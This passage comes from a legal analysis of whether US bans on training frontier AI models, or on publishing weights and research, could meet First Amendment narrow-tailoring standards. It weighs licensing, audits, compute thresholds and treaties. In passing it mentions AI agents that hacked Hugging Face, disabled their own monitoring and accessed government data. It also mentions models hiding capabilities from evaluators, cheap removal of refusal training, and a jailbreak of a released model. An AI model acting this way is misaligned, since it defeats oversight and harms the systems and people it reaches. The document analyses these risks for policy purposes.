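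Their evidence is largely the events and statements described above, including the Hugging Face attack. They also cite incidents in which agents allegedly accessed a government health database and state vote-count data. They argue that the danger will grow as AI systems take over designing their successors.

The nonprofits must first show that they can sue. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. No report of a ruling in the nonprofits' case had appeared by early December.

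State officials have asked courts for orders less drastic than a federal ban. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and its motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times. On October 14, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. California's complaint focuses on OpenAI's failure to provide enough "safeguards and monitoring" (quoted in Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). A challenger to a federal ban could cite these requests as narrower alternatives that public officials considered adequate.

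### What a ruling would mean for a statute

The companies will probably ask the San Francisco court to dismiss the nonprofits' case. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so letting the case continue would not mean that AI can cause extinction. The judge might also dismiss the case without deciding whether the danger is real, by finding that the nonprofits lost no money or property, or that courts should leave such a complicated question to the legislature. The second reason would help Congress defend a ban, because it would treat the decision as one for elected officials.

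A preliminary injunction would mean more. California judges compare the harm each side would suffer from a wrong decision, and a plaintiff facing greater harm can win with a somewhat weaker case. Judge Warren reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article. But the judge could find a probable nuisance from the hacking alone, without deciding whether anything worse will follow. The judge could also order secure testing instead of a freeze, and a challenger to the federal ban would cite that order as proof that a less restrictive measure was available.

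If the companies argued that developing a model is speech, the court might have to be the first to decide whether it is. It could still avoid strict scrutiny. Under *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a content-neutral injunction must burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. The freeze would apply to models based on their capability, so the nonprofits would argue that it is content-neutral. A court that agreed could grant the freeze without deciding whether preventing extinction justifies a content-based law.

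The evidence from a trial could help both sides in a later case more than the verdict. The companies might have to produce internal incident reports, and their engineers would testify under oath and face cross-examination, which did not happen in *Progressive*. Under California law, a company that loses a factual dispute at trial sometimes cannot reopen it against a new opponent. A scientist or developer who took no part in the trial could still dispute the same facts, and so could the federal government if the companies won.

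## Whether a ban on training could be narrowly tailored

If a court accepted the danger from advanced AI, it would then ask whether a training ban was narrowly tailored to it. The example statute's ban would probably fail as written because it forbids training above 10^25 operations and gives developers no way to get permission. A challenger could propose a licensing law that might prevent nearly as many disasters. A ban with an approval process and an expiry date would have a better chance, especially if other countries adopted similar limits.

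### How close the fit must be

Much of the law on this point comes from attempts to protect children from pornography. In *Playboy*, the Supreme Court ruled against the government because it had not shown that blocking channels at a household's request was ineffective. Fewer than 0.5 percent of cable customers had requested blocking in more than a year, but the government had not ruled out that few customers had heard of it or that few had a problem to fix. The Court added that a less restrictive alternative can be adequate even if it is inconvenient or sometimes fails.

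The government also lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). Congress had threatened commercial websites with fines and prison if they posted material harmful to minors without checking visitors' ages. The challengers proposed filtering software that parents could install at home. Filters missed some pornography and blocked some innocent pages, but the Court said the government had to show that they worked less well than the statute. A commission that Congress had created found that filters were more effective than age checks, scoring filters 6.5 to 7.4 and age checks 5.5 to 5.9.

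Justice Breyer objected in dissent that children were still finding pornography even though filters were already on sale when Congress acted. In his view, calling filters an alternative amounted to telling Congress to do nothing. A government defending an AI ban could say something similar about state transparency laws, since California's had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But Breyer's opinion got only three votes, and the majority answered that if a law needed only to improve on existing rules, "any restriction on speech could be justified."

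The government's best precedent for defending a law that fits its purpose imperfectly is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams-Yulee v. The Florida Bar* (2015). Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for county judge, had mailed voters a letter asking for contributions and posted it online. She argued that a mass mailing would not make anyone doubt her fairness, so Florida should forbid only more personal requests. Chief Justice Roberts asked whether approaching two donors, or ten, was different from approaching one. He declined to make the state draw such lines, since the rule had to be narrowly tailored but not "perfectly tailored."

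That reasoning would help the government defend a compute threshold, since any threshold would cover some harmless models. However, Florida's rule stopped candidates from making one kind of request, which their campaign committees could still make for them, while a training ban would not let anyone train a covered model on a developer's behalf.

In the TikTok case, the D.C. Circuit (2024) asked whether an alternative would serve the government's goals "equally or almost equally effectively." The word "almost" helps challengers, because the government cannot win by showing that its law works slightly better. But the court deferred to security officials and rejected every alternative TikTok offered.

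### The alternatives a challenger would propose

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model.

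Disclosure requirements, such as published safety plans and incident reports, would be the easiest alternatives for the government to defeat. The D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's disclosure proposal because disclosure cannot cure secret manipulation. A published safety plan likewise does not stop a model from escaping. The challenger's best reply is that incident reports would warn Congress in time to pass a stronger law, but that is true only if smaller accidents come before a catastrophic one.

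Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of developers' safety practices. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own plan, but may not be able to tell whether the plan is good enough. In his September essay, Amodei proposed stationing outside evaluators in AI companies, where they could watch a training run as it happened. If Congress also let them halt a run, they could act much faster than an annual auditor.

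TikTok had offered the government something close to this. Oracle, an American software company, would have inspected TikTok's source code, and officials could have shut the platform down temporarily in some circumstances. After more than two years of negotiations and scores of drafts, the government concluded that it could not monitor compliance and did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. The court declined to second-guess that conclusion.

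An AI case would lack most of that record. Officials distrusted ByteDance because of China's power over the company, and would have less reason to distrust an American developer that invited evaluators in. They could still doubt that honest engineers and evaluators would notice if a model hid its capabilities. To prove this, the government should first try embedded evaluators and document what they missed.

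Liability would leave developers free to train but make them pay for the harm they caused. It works badly for extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Even in a smaller catastrophe, a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid the largest risks. Congress could allow extra damages for near misses or require insurance, but Anthropic has warned that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, which suggests that requiring insurance would do little.

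Licensing is the alternative most likely to defeat the ban. Mark and Scher describe "approval regulation," in which a developer would need government permission to train a model, release its weights or sell access to it. They borrow from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft's design before anyone may manufacture copies; the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews a drug in stages; and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactors to have features that prevent accidents. For AI, the equivalent features would include keeping a model on computers with no outside connection.

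Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow such a system even if the First Amendment protects the development of language models. A challenger would want to quote them because Scher worked on the draft treaty.

The government would answer that licensing requires a reliable test of whether a future model will obey people, and nobody has one. This is a strong argument against licensing but a weaker one for a flat ban. If regulators can tell safe models from dangerous ones, licensing should work about as well as a ban. If they can't, a law requiring convincing evidence of safety would keep them from approving any model, and so would prevent as much training as a ban. A flat ban therefore adds protection mainly against mistaken approvals. Such mistakes could be common if officials were under pressure to help American companies compete, and Congress might reasonably want a rule that left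 officials no discretion. But Congress would need evidence that the pressure would cause mistakes.

### When one failure is final

The government's best argument is that an alternative with any appreciable failure rate is not equally effective when a single failure could kill everyone. Parents can improve a filter that misses a pornographic page, but no one could write new rules after extinction. Mark and Scher note that governments usually regulate after a disaster, as when a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon led to the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration.

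The argument gets stronger as the number of attempts grows. Suppose developers would start 20 training runs over the next decade that would each end in catastrophe if nobody stopped it. If a law stops each run with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − *s*^20

A licensing system that stopped 95 percent of such runs would have a 64 percent chance of missing at least one, so a failure rate that looks small for one run can be intolerable for a whole industry. The chance would fall to 18 percent if the system stopped 99 percent of runs, and to about 2 percent if it stopped 99.9 percent.

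But this argument would let any government that described a terrible enough disaster reject every milder alternative to a ban because it might fail once. The argument would even defeat the training ban, since confiscating large data centers would probably have a lower failure rate, and confiscating smaller ones too would probably lower it further. The least-restrictive-means requirement would then not constrain the government in the cases where it most wanted to restrict speech.

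In his *Playboy* dissent, Justice Breyer quoted Justice Blackmun's remark that a judge "would be unimaginative indeed" if he could not think of something slightly less drastic. If any imaginable alternative were enough to strike down a law, Congress could never satisfy the least-restrictive-means test.

The ban would sometimes fail too. A company might hide a training run, or divide one among several data centers. If the ban stopped 98 percent of dangerous runs, it would still have a 33 percent chance of missing at least one of the 20. That is much better than licensing that stops 95 percent of them and much worse than licensing that stops 99 percent. *Ashcroft* requires this kind of comparison, so the government would have to show that licensing would fail substantially more often than the ban, not just that it might fail.

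Nobody can measure either rate today. That uncertainty hurts the government, because under *Playboy* it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. It could make a stronger case by identifying specifically how an alternative would fail, as officials did with TikTok's source code review. OpenAI's admission that its agents had been able to disable monitoring is useful evidence against any alternative that depends on monitoring.

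A challenger could also propose combining several safeguards. If an evaluator, an auditor and a licensing agency each missed 10 percent of dangerous runs for unrelated reasons, together they would miss only one in a thousand. But their mistakes would probably be related, because a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test could fool all three. The combined failure rate could then be close to 10 percent.

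### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Congress wants to stop dangerous models, but the statute covers models trained with a lot of computing power. Computing power is a useful substitute mainly because officials can estimate it before training starts, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once it exists. The data centers needed for such training are also hard to hide, and developers can tell from a numerical limit whether a training run is legal.

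The same number of operations can produce very different models. The exemption for scientific systems would not cover the harmless translation model, the earlier example of overinclusiveness, because that model produces general text. Under *Williams-Yulee*, a few such cases would not invalidate the law. The D.C. Circuit similarly tolerated the TikTok law's coverage of CapCut, a ByteDance video editor. The challengers argued that CapCut collected no user data and gave China no opportunity to manipulate content. The court thought that Congress could reasonably cover all of ByteDance's products, and that the challengers had not shown CapCut to be harmless.

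A bigger problem is that the amount of computing needed for a given capability falls as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability now requires 10^26 operations, and call the yearly improvement in efficiency *g*. After *t* years, the same capability requires:

10^26 / *g*^*t*

The table shows the result if efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year.

| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold improvement | Operations needed, sixfold improvement |
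|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The statute's threshold of 10^25 operations starts with a tenfold safety margin. That margin would last about 25 months if training became three times as efficient each year, and about 15 months if it became six times as efficient. After that, a developer could legally train a model with the capability that Congress meant to ban, and the statute would be underinclusive. The threshold would give developers a strong incentive to find more efficient methods, because every improvement would let them build a better model within the law.

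Congress could lower the threshold every year, as the House bill would let an official do. If methods improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall below 4.1 × 10^23 operations after five years, close to the roughly 3 × 10^23 that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If they improved sixfold a year, it would have to fall below 1.3 × 10^22. Many more universities and small companies could afford runs of that size, and many of them would be using older methods or working on harmless problems. Each reduction would therefore make the ban more overinclusive without making it stricter for a developer using the best methods.

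A threshold based on training also does not cover improvements that developers make afterward. Exemption (b) lets people keep using existing models, and they could improve those models without more training by giving them better tools, running many copies together or using more computing power for each answer.

Litigation delays would make the problem worse. In *Ashcroft*, the U.S. Supreme Court complained that the trial court's findings about the internet were over five years old, and it sent the case back partly so that the parties could update the record. The number of internet hosts had grown more than sixfold in roughly that time. If the computing needed for an AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. By the time the Court reviewed a threshold, the evidence supporting it could describe models that nobody used anymore.

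### If other countries keep training

An American ban does little good if a foreign developer builds the same model. In *Ashcroft*, a witness estimated that 40 percent of the material harmful to minors came from abroad, where the statute did not reach, and the Court expected more websites to move overseas if it upheld the law. Breyer thought covering the other 60 percent was still worthwhile. His view is reasonable for pornography, because a child who sees less of it suffers less harm, but it fits extinction less well, because one uncontrolled system anywhere could be enough to cause it.

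Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers have a 4 percent chance of causing extinction and foreign developers have an independent 2 percent chance. The total risk is about 5.9 percent. A perfectly enforced American ban would reduce it to 2 percent if nothing changed abroad. If researchers and investors moved overseas and doubled the foreign risk, the total would be 4 percent, which is still lower than without the ban. The ban would increase the total risk only if the foreign risk rose above 5.9 percent, perhaps because the leading developer was now in a country with weaker safety rules.

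The foreign risk could also fall. Foreign developers learn from American research and can train their models on the output of American ones, so an American halt might slow them. A court would need evidence about which effect was larger. The D.C. Circuit said that a gap invalidates a law only if the law gives its purpose "ineffective or remote support" or little additional help. A ban that cut the risk from 5.9 to 4 percent should pass that test.

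An American licensing law would not reach foreign developers any more than a ban would, so foreign development does not by itself make licensing a better alternative. The Court in *Ashcroft* favored filters over the statute partly because filters could block pornography from any country. The closest equivalents for AI are limits on exporting advanced chips, which can slow foreign developers without restricting anyone's speech, and better security for hospitals, power grids and laboratories, which helps no matter who trained the model. A challenger should propose these along with licensing. The government would reply that such defenses might stop today's agents but not a system much more capable than the people defending against it.

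The example statute also doesn't clearly apply outside the United States. Courts presume that federal laws apply only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, as the Supreme Court explained in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). An American company could therefore argue that it may train a covered model in Canada. Congress could easily fix this by adding a sentence that extends the ban to American companies and citizens abroad.

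A treaty would affect whether a ban is narrowly tailored more than any drafting choice would. If the other leading AI countries accepted the same limit and allowed inspections, the government would no longer have to explain why a domestic ban mattered while those countries kept training, and developers would have fewer places to move. The government would still have to show that the other countries were complying, since secret training abroad would raise the same problem.

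A treaty could not override the First Amendment. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a District of Columbia law against displaying signs critical of a foreign government within 500 feet of its embassy. The government cited the United States' duty under international law to protect diplomats' dignity. The Court pointed to a narrower federal law against harassing diplomats and held that the sign ban was not narrowly tailored. An AI treaty would be evidence that a ban works, but a court could still ask whether licensing would serve the treaty's purpose.

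If no treaty existed, the government could argue that no other country would agree to stop until the United States did. Judges might defer to that prediction because it concerns diplomacy rather than how AI models behave. Congress could strengthen the argument by having the ban lapse after two years if no other major AI country had adopted a similar limit.

### Drafting a ban that might survive

The most useful change would be a way for developers to get permission. The TikTok law had something similar. ByteDance could sell the app at any time, even after the deadline, and the new owner could show the same videos as before. The D.C. Circuit relied on this when it found the law narrowly tailored. Congress could add these two provisions to the example statute:

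> **Section 2A. Approval.** Section 2 does not apply to a training run that the agency has approved. The agency shall approve a run if the developer shows, under published criteria, that the model will remain under human control and will not enable mass killing. The agency shall decide within 90 days and give written reasons. A developer may challenge a refusal in federal court, where the agency must justify it. **Section 2B. Expiry.** Sections 2 and 2A expire three years after enactment.

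Section 2A would already include the alternative that a challenger would most like to propose. The agency could approve the translation model, which would make the compute threshold less overinclusive. It could also approve a training run in stages and test the model before each increase in size, though this would help only if the model was not already dangerous during training.

The state would have to run the approval process in good faith. In their Lawfare article on California's SB 1047, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote that a state could not reject every safety certification without reading it, or deliberately set standards that no developer could meet. They thought either practice would fail even a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. But they thought a state could apply a good-faith standard that no current model satisfied. They compared this to a ban on outdoor fires during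 a dry year, which would be constitutional even if it temporarily kept protesters from burning effigies.

A fire ban ends when enough rain has fallen, which officials can measure, but developers and officials might disagree for years about what counted as proof of control over AI. If neither side could prove its case, the result would depend on who had the burden of proof. Section 2A puts that burden on the developer before the agency but on the agency in court, so a judge who followed the statute would have to order approval whenever the agency could show only uncertainty. Keeping the burden on the developer in court would reduce the risk of approving a dangerous system, but if training is speech, it would also make the law much easier to strike down.

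If Congress renewed the ban only on new evidence, the three-year expiry date would address part of the Supreme Court's objection to outdated legislative records. Three years is still a long time to keep a fixed threshold, because the computing needed for a given capability could fall by a factor of 27 if efficiency improved threefold each year, or 216 if it improved sixfold. Congress would therefore need to review the threshold more often than the ban itself. A developer could also buy chips during the three years and start training the day the ban lapsed. The ban would then only have delayed the training, though the delay might be valuable if researchers used it to find better ways of controlling AI systems.

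A broader exemption for narrow systems would protect more harmless research, but it could also cover dangerous systems, such as a biology model that might help someone design a virus. Congress could reduce this risk by exempting specific fields, such as weather and translation, while still requiring approval for biological models. But naming more subjects would further weaken the argument that the law is content-neutral.

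Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that safety laws with enough of these compromises to survive the strictest constitutional tests would provide far less safety than laws written mainly to be effective. He thinks AI safety laws should not have to face those tests. He is writing mainly about limits on what AI systems may produce, but his argument also applies to a training ban. A regulator could approve a dangerous model, an exemption could cover one, or the ban could expire before anyone has solved the problem.

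He is right about those provisions, but not every improvement in tailoring reduces safety. Extending the ban to American companies overseas would make it both more effective and less underinclusive. Applying it to federal agencies would do the same if the danger is that nobody can control the model. Seriously investigating licensing and embedded evaluators would strengthen the government's case in court, and the government might find that one of them works. Tailoring and safety conflict over mistaken approvals. If even one could be fatal and no test can rule them out, the safest law is a flat ban, which is also the law a court is most likely to strike down.

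## Whether a ban on publishing weights or research could be narrowly tailored

A ban on publishing model weights would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing AI research. Weights are a finished product that anyone with enough computers can run, and nobody can get them back once a developer has posted them. A ban on research would mostly keep papers from people who will never train a large model, and other scientists may find the same methods within months. The weak point of both bans is that foreigners can publish what Congress forbids Americans to publish.

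### Releases that nobody can undo

When a company keeps its weights private and lets customers use the model over the internet, it can watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests and switch the model off. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut off two of its models for all customers in June 2026 after a federal order. A developer can do none of this once it has posted the weights. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them on a public forum about a week later.

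People who download weights can also change them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little more training can remove the refusals. Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models in 2023 for less than $200.

Liability and incident reports are poor alternatives to a weights ban because they work only after a release. Testing is a much better alternative because officials can test finished weights before a developer posts them. They can't test a model before it exists, which was the government's best argument against licensing training runs. The testers could strip out the safety training, as a criminal would, and measure how much the model helped with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The harmless translation model would pass, and the government would have trouble justifying a prison sentence for the developer who shared it.

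The government could answer that a model's weights stay available after its test results go out of date. Since people can improve a model without retraining it, one that passed in 2027 might be dangerous in 2030. That is a good reason to require a wide safety margin, but it does not justify banning the release of models that fall far below any dangerous level.

Congress could also require developers to wait before posting a model's weights. For example, a developer might have to offer the model through its own servers for a year while outsiders look for problems. This delay would be much less restrictive than a permanent ban, and it would prevent nearly as much harm if foreign developers release an equally capable model within that year.

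### What a four-month lead is worth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release many of the strongest open models. Even if American developers obeyed the weights ban, the public might get a similar model from China a few months later.

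A head start of a few months can matter in cybersecurity because it lets defenders fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. Gold recounts that Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to key partners so that they could secure critical software.

The case is weaker when the danger is extinction. Suppose a freely available model would create a danger spread evenly over the next ten years. Delaying its release by four months would remove about 3 percent of that danger, unless people used the time to build a lasting defense. A challenger would argue that such a small benefit fails the D.C. Circuit's test for laws with gaps.

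The government could answer that Epoch's estimate averages over general abilities, and that open models may be further behind in the skills that matter most, such as designing a virus. It could add that a ban might widen the gap, because foreign developers learn from American weights. Even if both points are correct, the delay would not be permanent. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, open models running on consumer hardware will eventually pose today's most serious risks.

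Congress could extend the ban to foreign releases by forbidding Americans to host or download them. Hugging Face would have to remove the files, which would stop casual users, but a determined person could still download them from a foreign website. The extension would also restrict the right to receive information from abroad, which the Supreme Court protected in *Lamont*, and it would not stop users in other countries. Stopping releases at their source would require a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

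### Publishing what someone else leaked

Secrets also get out through people who have no duty to the government to keep them. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), someone had illegally recorded a phone call in which a Pennsylvania teachers' union leader talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Fredrick Vopper, a radio host, who played it on the air. Federal law prohibited people from disclosing a call they had reason to know was illegally intercepted.

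The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected Vopper because he had taken no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. Justice Stevens wrote that it would be remarkable if a law-abiding person's speech could be "suppressed in order to deter conduct by a non-law-abiding third party."

The research ban does just that, because it punishes a scientist for explaining a method in order to stop other people who might one day build a dangerous model. A scientist who invented the method has a better claim than Vopper did, since nobody broke the law to obtain it. A journalist who printed a method leaked by an AI company's employee would be in nearly the same position as Vopper.

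*Bartnicki* leaves room for some restrictions on publication. Stevens acknowledged rare exceptions, such as child pornography, where the government may restrict speech to discourage other people's crimes. Justices Breyer and O'Connor, whose votes the majority needed, stressed that the recorded threat was a matter of unusual public concern. A leaked paper showing that a company was close to building superintelligence would surely qualify, but the equations in its appendix might not. Publishing leaked weights would be even harder to defend on this ground, because citizens could learn almost nothing about a public controversy from a file of numbers.

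### Why research is harder to restrict

AI safety and AI capability often depend on the same methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method so that AI systems would follow human wishes. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A paper on a similar discovery today would fall within the example statute's exemption for safety research, but it would also let developers build a useful model with far less computing power. Congress would have to either suppress safety research or leave a large gap in the ban.

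The ban would also hide evidence that Congress needs. The right compute threshold depends on how fast training is becoming more efficient. Outsiders could still debate a claim about efficiency under the exemption for policy discussion, but they couldn't check it without seeing the method.

Keeping a method secret may achieve little. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a new kind of encryption, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT found the same method in 1977 and published it. AI researchers have caught up faster. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results.

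The o1 case also shows that leading companies already keep valuable methods secret. So the ban would mostly silence university scientists and the developers who still publish, and it would remove only the part of the risk that comes from their papers.

The example statute also has a drafting flaw. It restricts methods that reduce the computation needed to train a covered model, but it defines a covered model as one whose training used at least 10^25 operations, so no method can bring the computation needed below that threshold. A paper showing how to get the same abilities from 10^24 operations is the kind Congress should fear most, but unless the method also reduced the money or skill needed, its author could argue that the statute does not cover it.

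### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher examine a system in which the government would classify AI research much as it classifies nuclear research. They expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably not weights, which serve only as instructions to a machine. This distinction gives the government another reason to defend a ban on publishing weights separately from a ban on publishing research.

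According to Mark and Scher, classifying a paper does not by itself restrain anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were classified when the New York Times obtained them, and the restraint began only when the government asked a court to stop publication. If a scientist refused to comply with a classification system for AI, the government would likewise have to go to court, where it would need hard evidence of immediate harm. Mark and Scher thought that evidence was still missing for AI. The break-ins of 2026 happened after they wrote, but did far less damage than a nuclear weapon would.

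In the September 2025 version of their paper, Mark and Scher described the burden as proving a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. In a December revision, they referred to "an imminent threat to national security" and said that classification "could therefore require prior restraints on publication." Publishing a paper on cheaper training would probably not pose either kind of threat. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised the project, called it "a starting point for future work" because constitutional law is outside its team's expertise.

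Punishing a scientist after publication would avoid the rule against prior restraints, but the trial could disclose more about the research. Mark and Scher point out that officials often discipline leakers privately because trials over leaked secrets can reveal more secrets. To convict someone under the research ban, prosecutors would have to show a jury that the method worked and how much it saved.

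### Secrecy orders and contracts

Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. Under the executive order reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, officials may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "identifiable or describable damage to the national security." Congress could apply these rules to AI research it funds, and a scientist who objected could turn down the money. But the companies that train the largest models mostly pay for their own research. The government also can't use a grant to control everything a scientist publishes. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition that dictated what groups said outside the funded program.

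Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act covers even private work on them. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says the Act may already apply to what AI models reveal about these weapons. The Act does not cover methods for training AI models.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 restricts private research more directly. If a defense agency thinks disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. An inventor who violates an order can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

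In 1978, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device. The university protested, and the government lifted the order about two months later. The House committee report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reviews the secrecy order system, along with controls on cryptography and nuclear information. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act violates the First Amendment. The Act is milder than a ban on publishing AI research because it limits orders to one year and provides compensation, but an AI researcher can avoid the Act by posting a method without seeking a patent.

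Contractual restrictions on publication have held up best in court. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of South Vietnam without submitting it for the review that his employment agreement required. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. *Till Death Do Us Part* (Casey, 2016) explains that most intelligence employees must agree to lifelong review as a condition of access to secrets. The duty covers speeches and novels as well as memoirs.

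Reviewers tend to cut too much. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit upheld an injunction requiring another former CIA officer to submit his writing for review, but limited it to classified information. According to the Cato Institute, the CIA first tried to delete 339 items from his book and defended only 168 of them at trial.

An author who sues over a deletion is also at a disadvantage. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the D.C. Circuit told judges to defer to the CIA's reasoned explanation of why information was secret. In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), a former employee of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory challenged the government's refusal to approve his manuscript, but officials would not let his lawyer see the classified passages.

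Congress could require anyone who receives secret AI research from a federal agency to sign a contract agreeing to review before publication. Requiring every AI company to impose the same contract on its staff would be legally riskier, because employees would give up speech rights without getting access to government secrets. Neither requirement would cover a scientist who hadn't signed a contract.

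### Flu papers and encryption software

The government has sometimes asked scientists to withhold results voluntarily. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with American funding, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a federal advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Officials hoped to give those details to scientists with a legitimate need, but never set up a workable way to do so.

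In March 2012, the board reviewed revised papers and supported publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before publication, then granted it. Both papers were published by the end of June. The board's request delayed them by a few months and gave experts time to discuss the danger. No American court had to get involved because the request was not an order. The same approach might work for an AI method if its author were willing to wait.

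American export controls on encryption failed. In the 1990s, programmers needed a license to send strong encryption software abroad or post it online. Printed books were exempt, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a book, and volunteers overseas scanned it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in 2000 before they ruled.

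### The 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

The government used export controls on AI models in June 2026. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter on June 12 requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, in any country, used Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Gold reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the version meant for the public. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' models.

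To comply, Anthropic turned off both models for everyone. On June 26, the department let selected organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. The order had lasted 18 days, and no known lawsuit challenged it. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

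The order is little help in judging a weights ban, because Anthropic had never offered to publish its weights. But the rule was aimed at foreigners and also shut out Americans, which shows how easily a restriction on one audience can become a ban for all. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, objected that the government had not restricted other models with similar hacking abilities and had imposed the rule without clear and fair standards. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, criticized the White House for running a "de facto AI model licensing system" under a framework it would not make public. A statute would need published standards that applied to every developer.

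### A narrower research ban

These precedents suggest a research ban that names particular methods, lasts a limited time and allows disclosure to some readers. Congress could replace section 4 of the example statute with this:

> **Section 4. Listed methods.** (a) The agency may list a training method if it finds that the method would at least halve the computation needed to match the abilities of a covered model, and that nobody has published an equivalent method anywhere.
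>
> (b) A person whom the agency has notified of a listing may not knowingly disclose enough detail for a skilled engineer to use the method.
>
> (c) A person may disclose a listed method to Congress, a court or a safety researcher approved under published criteria. Anyone may describe its results and dangers, and may criticize the listing.
>
> (d) Within 14 days of listing a method, the agency must ask a federal court to confirm the listing, and must prove that disclosure would seriously increase the risk of mass death. Both sides may examine the evidence.
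>
> (e) A listing ends after six months, or as soon as the method becomes public. The court may renew it once, on new evidence.

This version fixes several problems. Scientists would know what they could not publish, and Americans could repeat anything that foreigners had already published. It would cover the paper on 10^24 operations because it measures a method against a model's abilities. It would also stop a scientist from emailing a method to a foreign laboratory, though that would mean restricting private conversations.

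The agency would still have to learn about a method before anyone published it. Most scientists would post their papers without telling the agency, so it would list a method only after it was public. Congress could require scientists to submit every AI paper in advance, but that would put an entire field of science under government licensing.

Another problem is that a second team could discover the method independently and would be free to publish it until the agency notified them. The agency could notify every laboratory in the field, but a warning specific enough to be fair would also help those laboratories find the method.

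Even the 50 percent minimum is easy to get around, since two papers that each saved 30 percent would together save 51 percent.

The agency might also be too slow, because it would first have to write rules for listing methods and approving readers. By Mark and Scher's figures, a major federal regulation can take up to 90 days in White House review, up to 60 in public comment and up to 90 more in final review. The total is about eight months, twice the estimated lag between open and closed models. They recommend that Congress exempt an AI agency from the White House reviews.

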